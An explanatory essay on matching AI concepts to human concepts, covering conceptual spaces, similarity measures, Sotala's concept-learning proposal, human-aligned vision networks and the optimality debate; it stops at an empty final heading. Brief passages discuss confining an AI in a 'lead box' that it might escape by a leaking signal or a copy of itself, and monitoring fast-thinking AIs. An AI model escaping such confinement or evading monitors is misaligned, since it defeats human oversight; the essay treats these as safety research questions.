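# Matching an AI's concepts to human concepts, and whether that takes a human-like body

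## What a concept space is and how two of them can be compared

A concept is a way of grouping things or situations that lets a learner recognise new cases, predict how they will turn out and judge whether they are good or bad. "Dog" and "blue" are concepts, as are "pain", "consent" and "betrayal". People state much of what they value in words like the last three. If an artificial intelligence (AI) groups the world differently, it may misunderstand values stated in those words. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to agree on concepts before they can agree on values. Their examples include an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because, according to them, it had no concept of someone crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

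*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, already raised the worry that an AI might not learn the concept people meant to teach it. The paper considered how to confine an AI that only answers questions. One option was a rule such as "stay within this lead box here". People know roughly what that forbids, but it is hard to spell out whether it covers, for example, a radio signal that leaks through a seam or a copy of the program on another computer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that anyone could define the phrase rigorously, so they considered feedback instead, where people mark the AI's behaviour as good or bad and the AI works out the concept from the marks. They doubted this would work either. Most people draw the right generalisation from a few corrections, but people have a common genetic design that the AI would lack. Children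 learn to share, for instance, partly because evolution has disposed them to help those who help them back. A machine without that disposition could be given the same lessons and form a different concept.

Armstrong returned to the difficulty with a toy example in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI is rewarded for pictures of happy people. In the training pictures, every smiling person has the word "happy" written across the image and every unsmiling one has "sad". "Happy" could mean either the smile or the printed word, since every example fits both. The two readings lead to different results only once the AI can change the text.

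### Two definitions of a concept

Cognitive science has no standard definition of a concept (the philosopher Edouard Machery would drop the term altogether), but two compatible definitions are enough for this debate. One, from neuroscience, is that a concept is a pattern of brain activity that joins several senses and actions. A person's concept of a dog includes how dogs look, how they bark, how their fur feels and the arm movement for throwing them a ball. Some brain areas combine this information, and activity in those areas can reactivate the sensory patterns. Perceptual symbol theory is a whole account of thought built on this idea.

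Shinkareva and colleagues (2011) tested whether such patterns carry over from words to pictures and from one person to another. They scanned people looking at the names of tools and dwellings and, separately, at line drawings of the same things. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell categories apart, on the word scans of all but one participant, then tested it on that participant's drawing scans. It reliably picked the right category for 8 of the 12 participants. This is decent evidence that people of similar background have somewhat similar patterns, although telling tools from dwellings is a coarse test.

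The geometrical definition comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University. His *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004) starts from judgements of similarity. Each respect in which people find things alike or different, such as temperature, weight, pitch, brightness or height, is a quality dimension. A collection of these dimensions makes up a concept space (he writes "conceptual space"). An object is a point in the space, with one coordinate per dimension, and a concept is a region of the space. The closer two points lie, the more similar the objects are.

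He means the geometry literally. Weight is a half-line that begins at zero. Taste may be a tetrahedron with saline, sour, sweet and bitter at its corners, though he mentions rival models. Some dimensions have only a branching structure, like the tree of species. The distance between two animals in that tree is the length of the path that connects them, so a whale is closer to a rat than to a fish.

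Some dimensions of a concept space seem to be innate. Others develop with age. Until they were about five, the children in Piaget's experiments confused the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. Other dimensions depend on culture (some cultures treat time as a circle), and a few come from science, as when Newton separated mass from weight. Two people can therefore use the same word even though their concept spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Rane and colleagues remark that an adult and a young child who has no concept of volume might find it hard to agree on a fair share of juice.

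Gärdenfors adds the restriction that a natural concept should occupy a convex region, meaning that if two points belong to the region, so does every point between them. A natural concept is roughly one that people can learn without a verbal description and that most languages express simply. For example, any color between two shades of blue is also blue. The restriction fits the well-known finding that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others (a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is). Suppose each category $i$ has a best example, or prototype, $p_i$, and we assign each new item to the category with the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, this rule divides the space into convex regions, one around each prototype.

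Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that the case for straight-line distance is weak. Under other measures of distance, or where people weight the dimensions differently for different concepts, the regions may not be convex, and a combination of two convex properties may not be either. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) proposes a looser requirement, that regions be star-shaped, meaning that straight lines from some central point to every other point in the region stay inside it. The dispute matters little for comparing two spaces, because a comparison can use the similarities between items and ignore the shapes of regions.

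A more serious gap is that researchers know the dimensions of very few spaces. Gärdenfors concedes that almost all successful measurements have been of perceptual qualities. He thinks concepts based on the functions of artefacts or on people's social roles obviously have some geometrical structure too, but admits that not much is known about it. The dimensions of concepts like "bribe" and "consent" are among those still unknown.

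### Colour as a worked case

Colour is the best-mapped concept space, and its structure differs greatly from the physics of light. The pure lights of a rainbow lie on a line, ordered by wavelength from violet to red. In *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors explains that experienced hue instead runs in a circle, from red through yellow and green to blue and back to red. Saturation (from grey to vivid) and brightness (from black to white) add two straight dimensions, and the three together form a spindle-shaped solid.

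The visual system produces the circle of hues. Most people have three types of cone, the eye's colour receptors, each with its own range of sensitivity. A single cone's response depends only on the rate at which it absorbs photons. *Sex and vision II* explains that all information about a photon's wavelength is lost once the cone absorbs it. The nervous system recovers colour by comparing different types of cone. According to opponent-process theory, which *Spaces in the Brain* describes, it takes differences along three channels: red against green, blue against yellow, and black against white. The red–green and blue–yellow channels span a plane, and a hue is a direction in that plane, so hues form a circle, as compass bearings do. Violet light also excites the red side of the red–green channel a little, which puts violet next to red although their wavelengths lie at opposite ends of the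 visible range.

The receptor signals fill a cube, while experienced colour has the shape of a double cone, and *Spaces in the Brain* points out that neither directly represents the spectrum of light. Hues are also spread unevenly across the spectrum. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* notes that the yellow band of a rainbow is conspicuously narrow beside the red, green and blue ones, even though wavelength varies smoothly. The space also depends on the eye. Blough, in *The Perception of Similarity*, shows a reddish circle of dots that most people can pick out from its surroundings. People with protanopia, a form of red-green colour blindness, will probably miss it because they see the dots and the background as much the same hue.

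Psychologists recover such shapes from ratings. In 1954 Ekman had 31 people rate the similarity of every pair among 14 colours, with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres, on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical), according to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software. Averaging the ratings and dividing by 4 gives a similarity matrix, a table with one number between 0 and 1 for each of the 91 pairs. Multidimensional scaling then arranges the colours as points so that the distances between them reflect these similarities as closely as possible.

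*A Semantic Space of Color Names* applies the method to made-up words. Three Russian subjects learned three-letter nonsense names for 20 colours, then rated how different the colours were with only the names in front of them. After a little training, the names fell into four clusters: violets, blues, greens, and yellows through reds. After more training, scaling the ratings produced the full circle of hues. The sample is tiny, but in these three people, judgements made from nonsense words came to reproduce the geometry of colour experience without the colours present.

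### Concepts as vectors

An artificial neural network holds its concepts as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The network consists of layers of simple units. When it receives a word or a picture, each unit in a layer produces a number. Together these numbers form a vector, which gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit (often thousands). That point is the network's representation of the input, the internal state that stands for it. Training adjusts the connections between units until the outputs are right, and in the process, inputs that the network should handle similarly tend to end up near each other.

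A concept may then appear as a cluster of points or as a direction. Rane and colleagues give the example of a language model in which the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". To find a direction for "striped", researchers can collect the vectors for striped pictures and for random ones, fit a flat boundary between the two sets, and take the direction at right angles to it, which is called a concept activation vector.

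Distance tracks similarity in a network's space, as it does in Gärdenfors's spaces, but the network's axes are seldom quality dimensions. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and Rane and colleagues report that mapping a network's vectors to concepts people understand has proven difficult. Axes also differ between networks. If someone trains the same design twice from different random starting points, unit 17 in one network will usually have nothing to do with unit 17 in the other, so comparing coordinates one by one is useless.

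### Two basic comparisons

The way round this is to compare relations between items. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, describe the procedure: show both systems the same items, obtain a similarity for every pair from each system, and compare the two tables. People can simply rate the pairs. For a network, researchers often compute the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$,

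$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A language model can also answer the question that people answer. In one prompt that Sucholutsky and Griffiths reproduce, the model gets the computer codes for a red and a purple, with a request to rate their similarity from 0 to 1, and the answer is 0.3.

Write $a_{ij}$ for the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in system A, $b_{ij}$ for their similarity in system B, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages over all pairs. The correlation of the two similarity matrices is

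$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(a_{ij}-\bar a)(b_{ij}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(a_{ij}-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(b_{ij}-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The condition $i<j$ counts each pair once and leaves out the comparison of an item with itself. A value of 1 means that the similarities in B increase exactly linearly with those in A, 0 means that there is no linear relation, and −1 means that they decrease exactly linearly, so the pairs most similar in A are the least similar in B.

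Correlation takes in near and distant pairs alike. Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. Let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in system A, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in system B. For $n$ items the overlap is

$$O_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

the share of neighbours that the two systems have in common, averaged over items. Two unrelated spaces would score about $k/(n-1)$ by luck.

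Take five concepts: gift, donation, bribe, fraud and theft. Suppose a person and a machine give them these (invented) similarities:

| Pair | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| gift – donation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| fraud – theft | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| gift or donation – fraud or theft (four pairs) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bribe – gift | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| bribe – donation | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| bribe – fraud | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| bribe – theft | 0.6 | 0.2 |

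The machine sorts by the visible act, which in a bribe is somebody willingly handing something over. The person also considers what the giver wants in return and who loses as a result.

The correlation over the ten pairs is about 0.60. The overlap, with $k=2$, compares each concept's two nearest neighbours in the two systems. "Gift" scores 2/2 because its nearest neighbours are "donation" and "bribe" in both. "Donation", "fraud" and "theft" also score 2/2. "Bribe" scores 0/2 because its nearest neighbours are "fraud" and "theft" for the person but "gift" and "donation" for the machine. The average overlap is $(1+1+0+1+1)/5=0.8$, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

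Both scores are averages, so they can look respectable even when one concept is badly misplaced. The correlation would be exactly 1 without "bribe", but it is −0.86 on the four pairs that involve "bribe". That misplaced concept is the one that matters if an AI is told to accept gifts and refuse bribes, yet among a thousand concepts its effect on either score would be too small to notice.

### From concepts to values

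Correlation and overlap measure how concepts relate to one another, but not their grounding, which is the connection of a word or internal symbol to what it is about, through perception, action, feeling or other people's use. If one person hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one while another thinks of a tart green one, they still understand each other. Rane and colleagues argue that this is because both connect the word to similar sensory, social and linguistic experience. They also cite W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and no amount of watching the speaker will settle which.

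Embodiment means having a body whose senses, movements and internal states shape what one learns. The three types of cone are a small example. Gärdenfors suggests that people also first get their notion of force from their own bodies, and later extend it to other people and to objects. Human bodies also have innate drives, such as hunger and the aversion to pain, which make some things matter to a child before anyone has taught it anything.

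Value transfer means getting an AI to act on what people value, including in cases nobody showed it. The lead box is a problem of value transfer because whoever writes the rule wants it to cover escape routes that nobody has thought of. A shared concept would help with that, but an AI can share a concept with people without sharing their motives, just as a con artist can understand trust very well and still exploit it.

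Researchers disagree about whether human and machine concepts would come to match unaided. In *Concept Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj_Sotala (2015) hypothesised that there is an optimal way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, and that different kinds of learners will tend to find it. A commenter, jacob_cannell, thought this followed from the notion of optimality, because once the data, goal and computing limits are fixed, there is only one best solution, apart from equivalent encodings. Sotala replied that a match with people requires more than that. The same organisation would have to be best for both living cells and digital computers, which he thought unlikely to be literally true. Evolution would also have to have brought the brain close to that organisation, and he expected the brain to fall short in recent pursuits such as abstract mathematics. The need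 to communicate may also encourage a match. Gärdenfors cites Jennifer Freyd's proposal that concept spaces get some of their structure from people's need to share knowledge. If so, an AI that has to talk with people would face some of the same pressure.

If an AI's concepts do not come to match human concepts on their own, designers would have to produce the match. They disagree about whether this would require copying only the way people learn or also a human-like body and drives. Others hold that an AI can be safe without human-like concepts. It is also unsettled whether an AI with matching concepts would share human values. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call similar representations a prerequisite for shared values, which is a weaker claim than saying they are enough. Someone would also have to check the match, and no list of test items can establish how the system groups situations that are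 not on the list.

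## The proposal to build a learner that forms concepts as people do

In *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, a 2015 workshop paper, Sotala proposed trying to produce a match by building an AI that learns its concepts roughly as people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was a research associate, published the abstract. He argued that a sophisticated AI may have to base its behaviour on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights. Nobody can give these an explicit formal definition, but the AI must still acquire them if it is to behave as people want. The human brain seems to generate its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. He suggested that it might therefore be feasible to build an AI that uses similar rules and could learn similar concepts.

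An early draft confused one reader because it called for an accurate specification of concepts that it had just described as impossible to define. Sotala explained that defining a concept means listing necessary and sufficient criteria for it, while specifying one is broader and includes building a system that can learn the concept without such a list. Another reader compared this to teaching somebody about the moon, either by describing it very precisely or by pointing at it.

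Pointing only works if the learner and the teacher share rules for generalising from it. Quine's linguist cannot settle what "gavagai" means by watching, but a child who hears "rabbit" a few times usually gets it right, presumably because the child already tends to group things much as adults do. An AI with the same tendency could learn "well-being" from a manageable number of examples, while even a very large number might not rule out the wrong reading for an AI without it.

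### How many rules does the brain use?

If evolution had built a separate mechanism for each kind of concept, such as animals, tools or fairness, an engineer copying human learning would have to find and reproduce them all. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay in the same forum discussions, contrasts this with the "universal learner" hypothesis, that one general procedure accounts for most learning. The essay traces the hypothesis to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a simple and uniform architecture. If the tissue is much the same everywhere, the learning procedure may be too, and differences in what people learn may come mostly from differences in input. The essay reports that this view is the more popular one in computational neuroscience, although uniform tissue is only indirect evidence of a uniform procedure.

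Sotala's forum posts draw on other kinds of evidence, including Shinkareva's brain-scan experiment with tools and dwellings. He took it to suggest that people of similar background have fairly similar concept spaces. This similarity would be expected if everyone used the same few rules, but also if people had grown up around the same tools and dwellings, whatever rules they used.

He also suggested that one of the rules might be to group situations partly by what the learner can get out of them. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A situation's reward is what the system gets there immediately, and its value is the total reward the system can expect from there onwards. A situation with no reward of its own can have a value of 5 if it is one step away from a reward of 5. Suppose four different situations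 each allow some action that leads to the same reward. A learner that groups the four under one concept has less to remember and can act sensibly when it meets a fifth, so the concept helps it get rewards.

A DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games gives the proposal some support. It reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games. DeepMind published a map of how the program represented situations in *Space Invaders*. Screens of similar value were close together on the map even when they looked quite different, and some screens that looked alike were far apart because their values differed. Sotala called this a primitive concept space.

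Some readers doubted that the program's concepts were human-like. One questioned whether it had any concept of a ship, a shield or a bullet, and said that human players would quickly adapt if the ship fired downwards from the top of the screen. Another thought its concepts were surely alien, because its world consisted of coordinates and patterns of movement that people can only follow once they appear as a picture. On this view, even if the program and a human player share a rule for forming concepts, they apply it to different material. Other readers objected that much concept formation has little to do with reward, and that brain cells that are active together tend to connect whether or not a reward follows. Sotala agreed that people also learn without reward, sometimes out of curiosity.

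The Atari case is a problem for the proposal if the proposal is only about rules. What a learner learns depends on its rules, its observations and its rewards. The brain may well have few enough rules to copy, but an engineer who copied them perfectly would still have to get the observations and rewards right.

### Four obstacles

Sotala himself named four obstacles. In a draft of the abstract, he called them possible complications, and a reader replied that the paper treated them as core problems. In the final version, he called them "major challenges".

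One difficulty is that human thought is embodied, so a machine with no skin or arms would have to run the same learning rules on poorer input than a person gets. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo and Chen (2026) describe the brain as forming abstract concepts from sensory and motor experience and then using them without sensory input. They offer a neural network as a model of how people do this. Their work corresponds to the part of Sotala's proposal that copies the human mechanism for forming concepts, and it does not settle how much of the experience has to be human.

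Evolution has also left people with dispositions that served our ancestors. The inborn tendency to repay favours, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an AI would lack, is a plausible example. Copying only the general learning rules would leave these dispositions out. To copy them too, designers would need to know which ones shape the concepts that matter, and they may not want all of them. For example, a tendency to trust people who look like one's relatives probably affects many people's concept of a stranger, but few designers would deliberately build it into a machine.

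Concepts are also social. People settle what counts as a right or a promise by arguing, correcting children and going to court. A machine with perfectly human learning rules that studied the world alone would have no way to discover what a particular society counts as either. This seems the least troubling of the four problems for an AI that spends its time among people or their writings, since it can learn this as children do.

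The last obstacle is comparing the AI's concepts with human ones. Sotala suggested looking for a translation between a person's brain activity and the AI's internal states, but this test has its own difficulties.

Embodiment and the vestiges are more serious problems for the argument than the other two. They concern features of people that are not learning rules, so evidence that the brain uses few rules, however strong, doesn't resolve them.

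### A childhood for an AI

Sotala responded to some of this by proposing to copy the upbringing as well. In a discussion with readers, he described something like a childhood. The AI would start out weak, and its programmers would gradually increase its power and intelligence while it interacted with them in a training environment. They would tell it what they considered good and bad, and as it tried to get more approval, it would develop concepts that approximated human morality. It might even have a humanoid body at first, to connect its concepts to the world in a more human-like way.

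An AI too limited to alter Armstrong's happy pictures would never have to choose between the smile and the printed word, so its teachers would have no occasion to correct it. If its abilities grow slowly, each new ability brings a few new cases of this kind while the teachers can still notice and correct a mistake.

Sotala acknowledged that the plan fails if the AI's abilities grow quickly. An extended childhood requires a slow rise in capability and enough time to teach, and he said it might well prove infeasible. The reader he was talking to thought such a childhood was the most realistic way for general AI to arrive, but agreed that a sudden rise in capability would make it tricky. The reader expected that an AI at about the level of a human child could take over much of its own education by reading the internet. People would then need ways to speed up their supervision to match.

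Participants in an exchange about raising AIs in a virtual world also discussed supervision. One asked what would happen if the AIs thought up to millions of times faster than their teachers. Another answered that it would depend on the ratio of teachers to students. He thought one person might watch over a couple of dozen AI children unaided, and hundreds or even thousands with highly sophisticated tools for monitoring their thoughts. He didn't expect a problem in practice, because he thought the hardware for a human-level AI would at first cost about as much as a human salary, so teachers would be affordable. But even if teachers are affordable, one with a thousand students might not notice that one of them had misunderstood "consent".

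Sotala also worried that the programmers' values would strongly shape the AI's, which probably not everyone would accept. The person he was discussing this with thought it was more or less unavoidable unless somebody gave the first advanced AI away for free, and that even then most people would not put in the time to teach it.

To avoid both the long childhood and the small circle of teachers, Sotala imagined giving the AI a vast set of moral judgements and having it develop whatever concepts it needed to predict the right judgements. He recognised that a large enough and suitable set would be hard to find, and that people's judgements would conflict. But the conflict might be useful, since the AI would be sure only of the values nearly everybody agreed on. When a reader asked how a system that has learned to score sentences about moral situations would apply the scores to what it observes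 and does, Sotala conceded that he hadn't really thought about that.

### The funded project

The Future of Life Institute, which makes grants for AI safety research, recommended $20,000 for Sotala to continue the work. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project combining a literature review with experiments. Its starting point was that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) seemed to produce concepts similar to those psychologists had documented, in that both seemed to be hierarchical, with narrow categories nested inside broad ones. The project would apply existing deep-learning methods to moral concepts, meaning the concepts people use to define moral values. It would also return to the hypothesis about reward by investigating how far reinforcement learning affects how people's concepts and values develop.

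In a later paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala defined values along these lines, as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. He argued that the standard notion of a preference is not a satisfactory definition of a human value. If he is right, values and concepts are much the same kind of mental representation, and a machine that learned human concepts without the rewards that shaped them might lack part of the concept as well as the motive.

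### Training on human similarity judgements

There is a more direct way to get similar concepts, which skips the question of how people come by theirs. Sotala suggested it in his forum post of April 2015. Train the AI on its ordinary task, but add a constraint on its internal representations: a classifier that has learned to recognise concepts from human brain activity must also be able to pick out the same concepts inside the AI. In the usual notation of machine learning, the network would minimise

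$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{match}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures its errors on the task, $L_{\text{match}}$ measures how badly its representations fit the human ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the fit counts. He thought this might force similarities beyond those that the data would produce anyway.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did something close to this, using people's choices instead of their brain activity. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of them worked, announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in November 2025; the details and figures below come from the preprint. They argue that existing vision networks get fine distinctions roughly right but broad ones wrong. A network may place similar breeds of dog close together, yet fail to represent a dog and a fish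 as more alike than either is to a chair. One standard image classifier placed pictures of lizards near pictures of plants and fruit because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

The human data come from a simple task. A person sees pictures of three objects, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and picks the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair. To connect this to a network, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of the network's vectors for $i$ and $j$, which Muttenthaler and colleagues calculate as the dot product of the two. The network's probability of choosing $i$ and $j$ as the pair, and so $k$ as the odd one out, is

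$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the three probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between the similarities matter, because adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the probabilities.

The method has so far dealt with pictures of objects, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that has similarities. In the earlier example of "gift", "bribe" and "fraud", the person's invented similarities are 0.8 for bribe–fraud, 0.3 for gift–bribe and 0.1 for gift–fraud. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.48 that "gift" is the odd one out and 0.24 that "bribe" is. The machine's values for bribe–fraud and gift–bribe are swapped, so its most likely odd one out is "fraud", also at 0.48. Training would adjust the machine's vectors until its three probabilities were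 closer to the person's.

Muttenthaler and colleagues could not simply train every network on human choices, because these are expensive to collect. They had choices covering 1,854 objects, with one picture of each, and they used a network as a go-between:

1. They took a large pretrained image network as the "teacher" and left its inner workings alone. They learned only a transformation of its output vectors, $x' = Wx + b$, that made its odd-one-out probabilities fit the human ones. A penalty kept $W$ close to a plain rescaling of the whole space, so that objects mostly kept their nearest neighbours.
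2. They ran ImageNet, a much bigger collection of pictures, through the adjusted teacher and sorted the results into clusters. From these they drew new triplets, always two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each.
3. They trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty on moving too far from what the students had already learned.

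Steps 1 and 3 measure error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the probabilities to be matched, $q$ is the network's own, and the sum runs over the three possible pairs. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly, and about 0.09 for the person and the machine in the bribery example. Because the student is trained on probabilities and not just the winning answer, it also learns which choices people find difficult.

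The teacher matched people's choices on 61.7% of triplets from the original data, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Muttenthaler and colleagues put the highest score any model could reach at 66.67%, because people don't fully agree with one another.

They also collected new judgements from 473 people, at several levels of generality. On broad comparisons between very different kinds of thing, the untreated networks scored between 36.09% and 57.38%, so the worst was barely better than guessing. After training, all of them scored between 65.70% and 68.56%, higher than the 61.92% rate at which individual people agreed with the majority of the others. The networks could exceed that rate because they learned from many people's choices, and a good model of the average person will predict the majority's answer better than most individuals do.

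The gains on fine distinctions within a category were smaller. Most of the networks scored between 46.04% and 57.72% before training, and all the networks scored between 58.93% and 62.92% after it. One network had already scored 62.92% before training, so the best score did not improve. This fits the diagnosis that the networks mostly lacked broad structure.

After training, the networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. A network is close to guessing when its three probabilities are nearly equal, and people tend to take longer to answer when they are unsure. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.184 before training and between 0.479 and 0.506 afterwards. Nobody had trained the networks on response times, so this is better evidence of a human-like arrangement than another set of correct answers would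 be.

The networks mostly got better at other tasks as a result. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested them on ten sets of pictures, giving them a single labelled example of each category to learn from, and accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy also rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on a set of photographs that people recognise more reliably than machines do. The networks now grouped lizards with other animals, which helps when a network has to work out what "animal" means from one picture of a lizard.

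Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of pictures meant to resemble what people encounter in life, had severe difficulty matching human judgements. This is mild evidence that training on more human-like pictures would not be enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google models that handle language as well as pictures, did about as well as the better networks without special training, or slightly better, and clearly worse than the specially trained ones. Both Gemini models are old by now, so their results may not hold for their successors.

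### From objects to moral concepts

These results are good evidence that Sotala's second idea works for pictures of objects. A limited amount of human data changed how several quite different networks organize objects, and the change carried over to new pictures and to judgements by new people. The results don't support his original proposal, because the networks first learned in the ordinary way, using rules that weren't chosen to resemble a child's, and were corrected afterwards. If correction is enough, matching human concepts doesn't require finding out how the brain forms them.

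It is much less clear whether this would be enough for "consent" or "betrayal". In step 2 the teacher judges pictures that no person has compared, and everything after that relies on its guesses. That is reasonable for ImageNet, where most pictures show something similar to one of the 1,854 objects. With moral concepts, people worry about the cases that resemble nothing in the data, such as the leaking radio signal in the lead-box example. If the teacher is wrong about such a case, the students will copy the error.

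Moral similarity also depends heavily on why one is comparing. A bribe is like a gift if the question is who handed over what, and like a fraud if the question is who was wronged. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context in similarity judgements, or for higher-order relations (relations between relations). One fixed set of similarities works fairly well for a picture of a lizard, but a network would probably need several for a bribe, along with some idea of when each applies.

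Using brain recordings instead of choices, as Sotala originally suggested, would not obviously help, because the recordings can only teach a network distinctions that a classifier can detect in them. A classifier that tells tools from dwellings can force a network to separate the two, but Shinkareva's could not reliably tell them apart for every participant. To constrain "consent" in the same way, researchers would need recordings that reliably distinguish agreeing to something from giving in to it.

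Another difficulty is that people disagree. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that concepts may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws one might not want to copy. Their method turns differences of opinion into probabilities. Suppose that 60% of people group assisted suicide with murder, 40% group it with medical care, and everyone is certain. The network would learn the same 60:40 split from them as from a population in which everyone was unsure.

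## The view that shared data is enough to produce shared concepts

Training networks on human judgements makes sense if they would otherwise form different concepts from ours. Some people expect AI concepts to mostly match human ones without this training, because people and AI systems learn from much the same data. Andy Clark, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, made an early prediction of this kind in *You Are What You Eat* (2015). He wrote the essay for the website Edge, which had asked contributors what they thought about machines that think.

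Clark agreed that machines that learned from huge amounts of data would be opaque, but he doubted that they would be alien. Many people at the time thought they would become alien intelligences, since not even their designers could tell what they had learned. A machine that only folds proteins can learn from protein data alone, but a machine with general knowledge has to learn from the biggest store of general facts there is, the words and pictures that people leave on sites like Facebook and Amazon. It must find the features that best account for those records. Because people produced the records, Clark expected the features to be largely the ones people use, and he expected more data of this kind to make the machine less alien. He thought it might even apply emotional and ethical labels roughly as people do.

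He also doubted that a machine would need a human-like body to understand people. He thought it might come to appreciate baseball from the traces left by people who play and watch it, and he compared such a machine to a differently abled human being. He was less sure about emotion, which may depend on gut feelings and other bodily responses to danger, but he noted that these responses have left traces in the records too. He called the whole claim tentative and "at least a little playful".

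Clark was right about the training data, since developers later trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing. It is harder to establish whether training on this data gives the models human-like concepts.

### What word vectors show

In 2015 the best evidence for this view came from word embeddings, which assign a vector to every word. Sotala used them in his forum post on concept spaces. Suppose a system learns to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. Recording that kings are male helps it accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne". The same distinction helps with "man", "uncle" and many other words, so the system ends up with a direction in its space that corresponds to gender. This explains the parallel between man–king and woman–queen, although nobody labelled the words by gender.

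The geometry also allows crude translation. Researchers can build one space from English text and another from Mandarin text. Speakers of both languages talk about dogs, houses and mothers, so the two spaces should have roughly the same shape. If researchers line them up using some words whose translations they know, other words tend to land near their translations too. Pictures can go into the same space. A system that had learned to place photographs near the matching words put pictures of cats in roughly the right region, even though none of its training photographs showed cats.

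Sotala accepted the objection that the system picked up people's way of dividing the world because it was trained to predict text that people wrote. An AI that learned from cameras and its own experiments might not pick it up. He still found the result mildly suggestive, because human feedback about an AI's actions would implicitly contain the same divisions. If people label some actions as "leaving the box" and others as staying in it, their labels reflect how they think about boxes.

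The objection doesn't weaken Clark's bet, because he assumed the learner would have human data. But it does mean we can't tell from word vectors whether the world alone would lead a learner towards human concepts.

### The argument from optimality

Jacob Cannell, the commenter who thought that the same data, goal and computing limits allow only one best solution, made a claim of this broader kind. In his exchange with Kaj_Sotala, he granted that no real learner will find the optimum, because the search is intractable and the last improvements aren't worth the resources they take. But he thought a relaxed version of the argument still works, because the range of possible solutions "collapses to a point" as learners approach the optimum. Two very good learners should therefore resemble each other.

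Sotala's two conditions were that brains and computers share an optimum and that the brain be close to it. Cannell had some evidence for the first. V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, breaks an image down with Gabor filters, which detect small patches of stripes at a particular angle and width. Most layered artificial vision systems also learn filters like these in their first stage when they train on natural images. Brains and computers therefore seem to share a solution for this early stage of vision, although detecting stripes is much simpler than having a concept like "consent".

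The evidence on the brain is mixed. Sotala cited studies in which people combined sight with touch, or sight with hearing, almost as well as the best statistical method would. Cannell, who held the universal-learner view, did not share Sotala's doubt about abstract mathematics, and added that the cortex starts out with random connections. Sotala also found good evidence for a general learning procedure, but thought evolution had probably tuned it for ancestral tasks, and that people seem to have a specialised capacity for reasoning about one another. Cannell thought ordinary learning could produce that capacity. Their disagreement about social reasoning matters more for values than the one about mathematics. If Sotala is right, concepts like "betrayal" may depend a good deal on evolutionary tuning that an AI lacks.

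Another commenter, torekp, pointed out that Cannell's argument yields a single solution only for a given goal, and that nobody knows the brain's goal well enough to give it to an AI. A network that predicts the next word is solving a different problem from a child who wants to be fed and liked, even if both learn from the same sentences.

The step from "nearly optimal" to "nearly the same" is also doubtful. Two roads between the same cities can be almost equally short and pass through entirely different towns. Cannell may be right that learning problems rarely have such different near-optimal solutions, but near-optimality alone doesn't rule them out.

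### Natural abstractions

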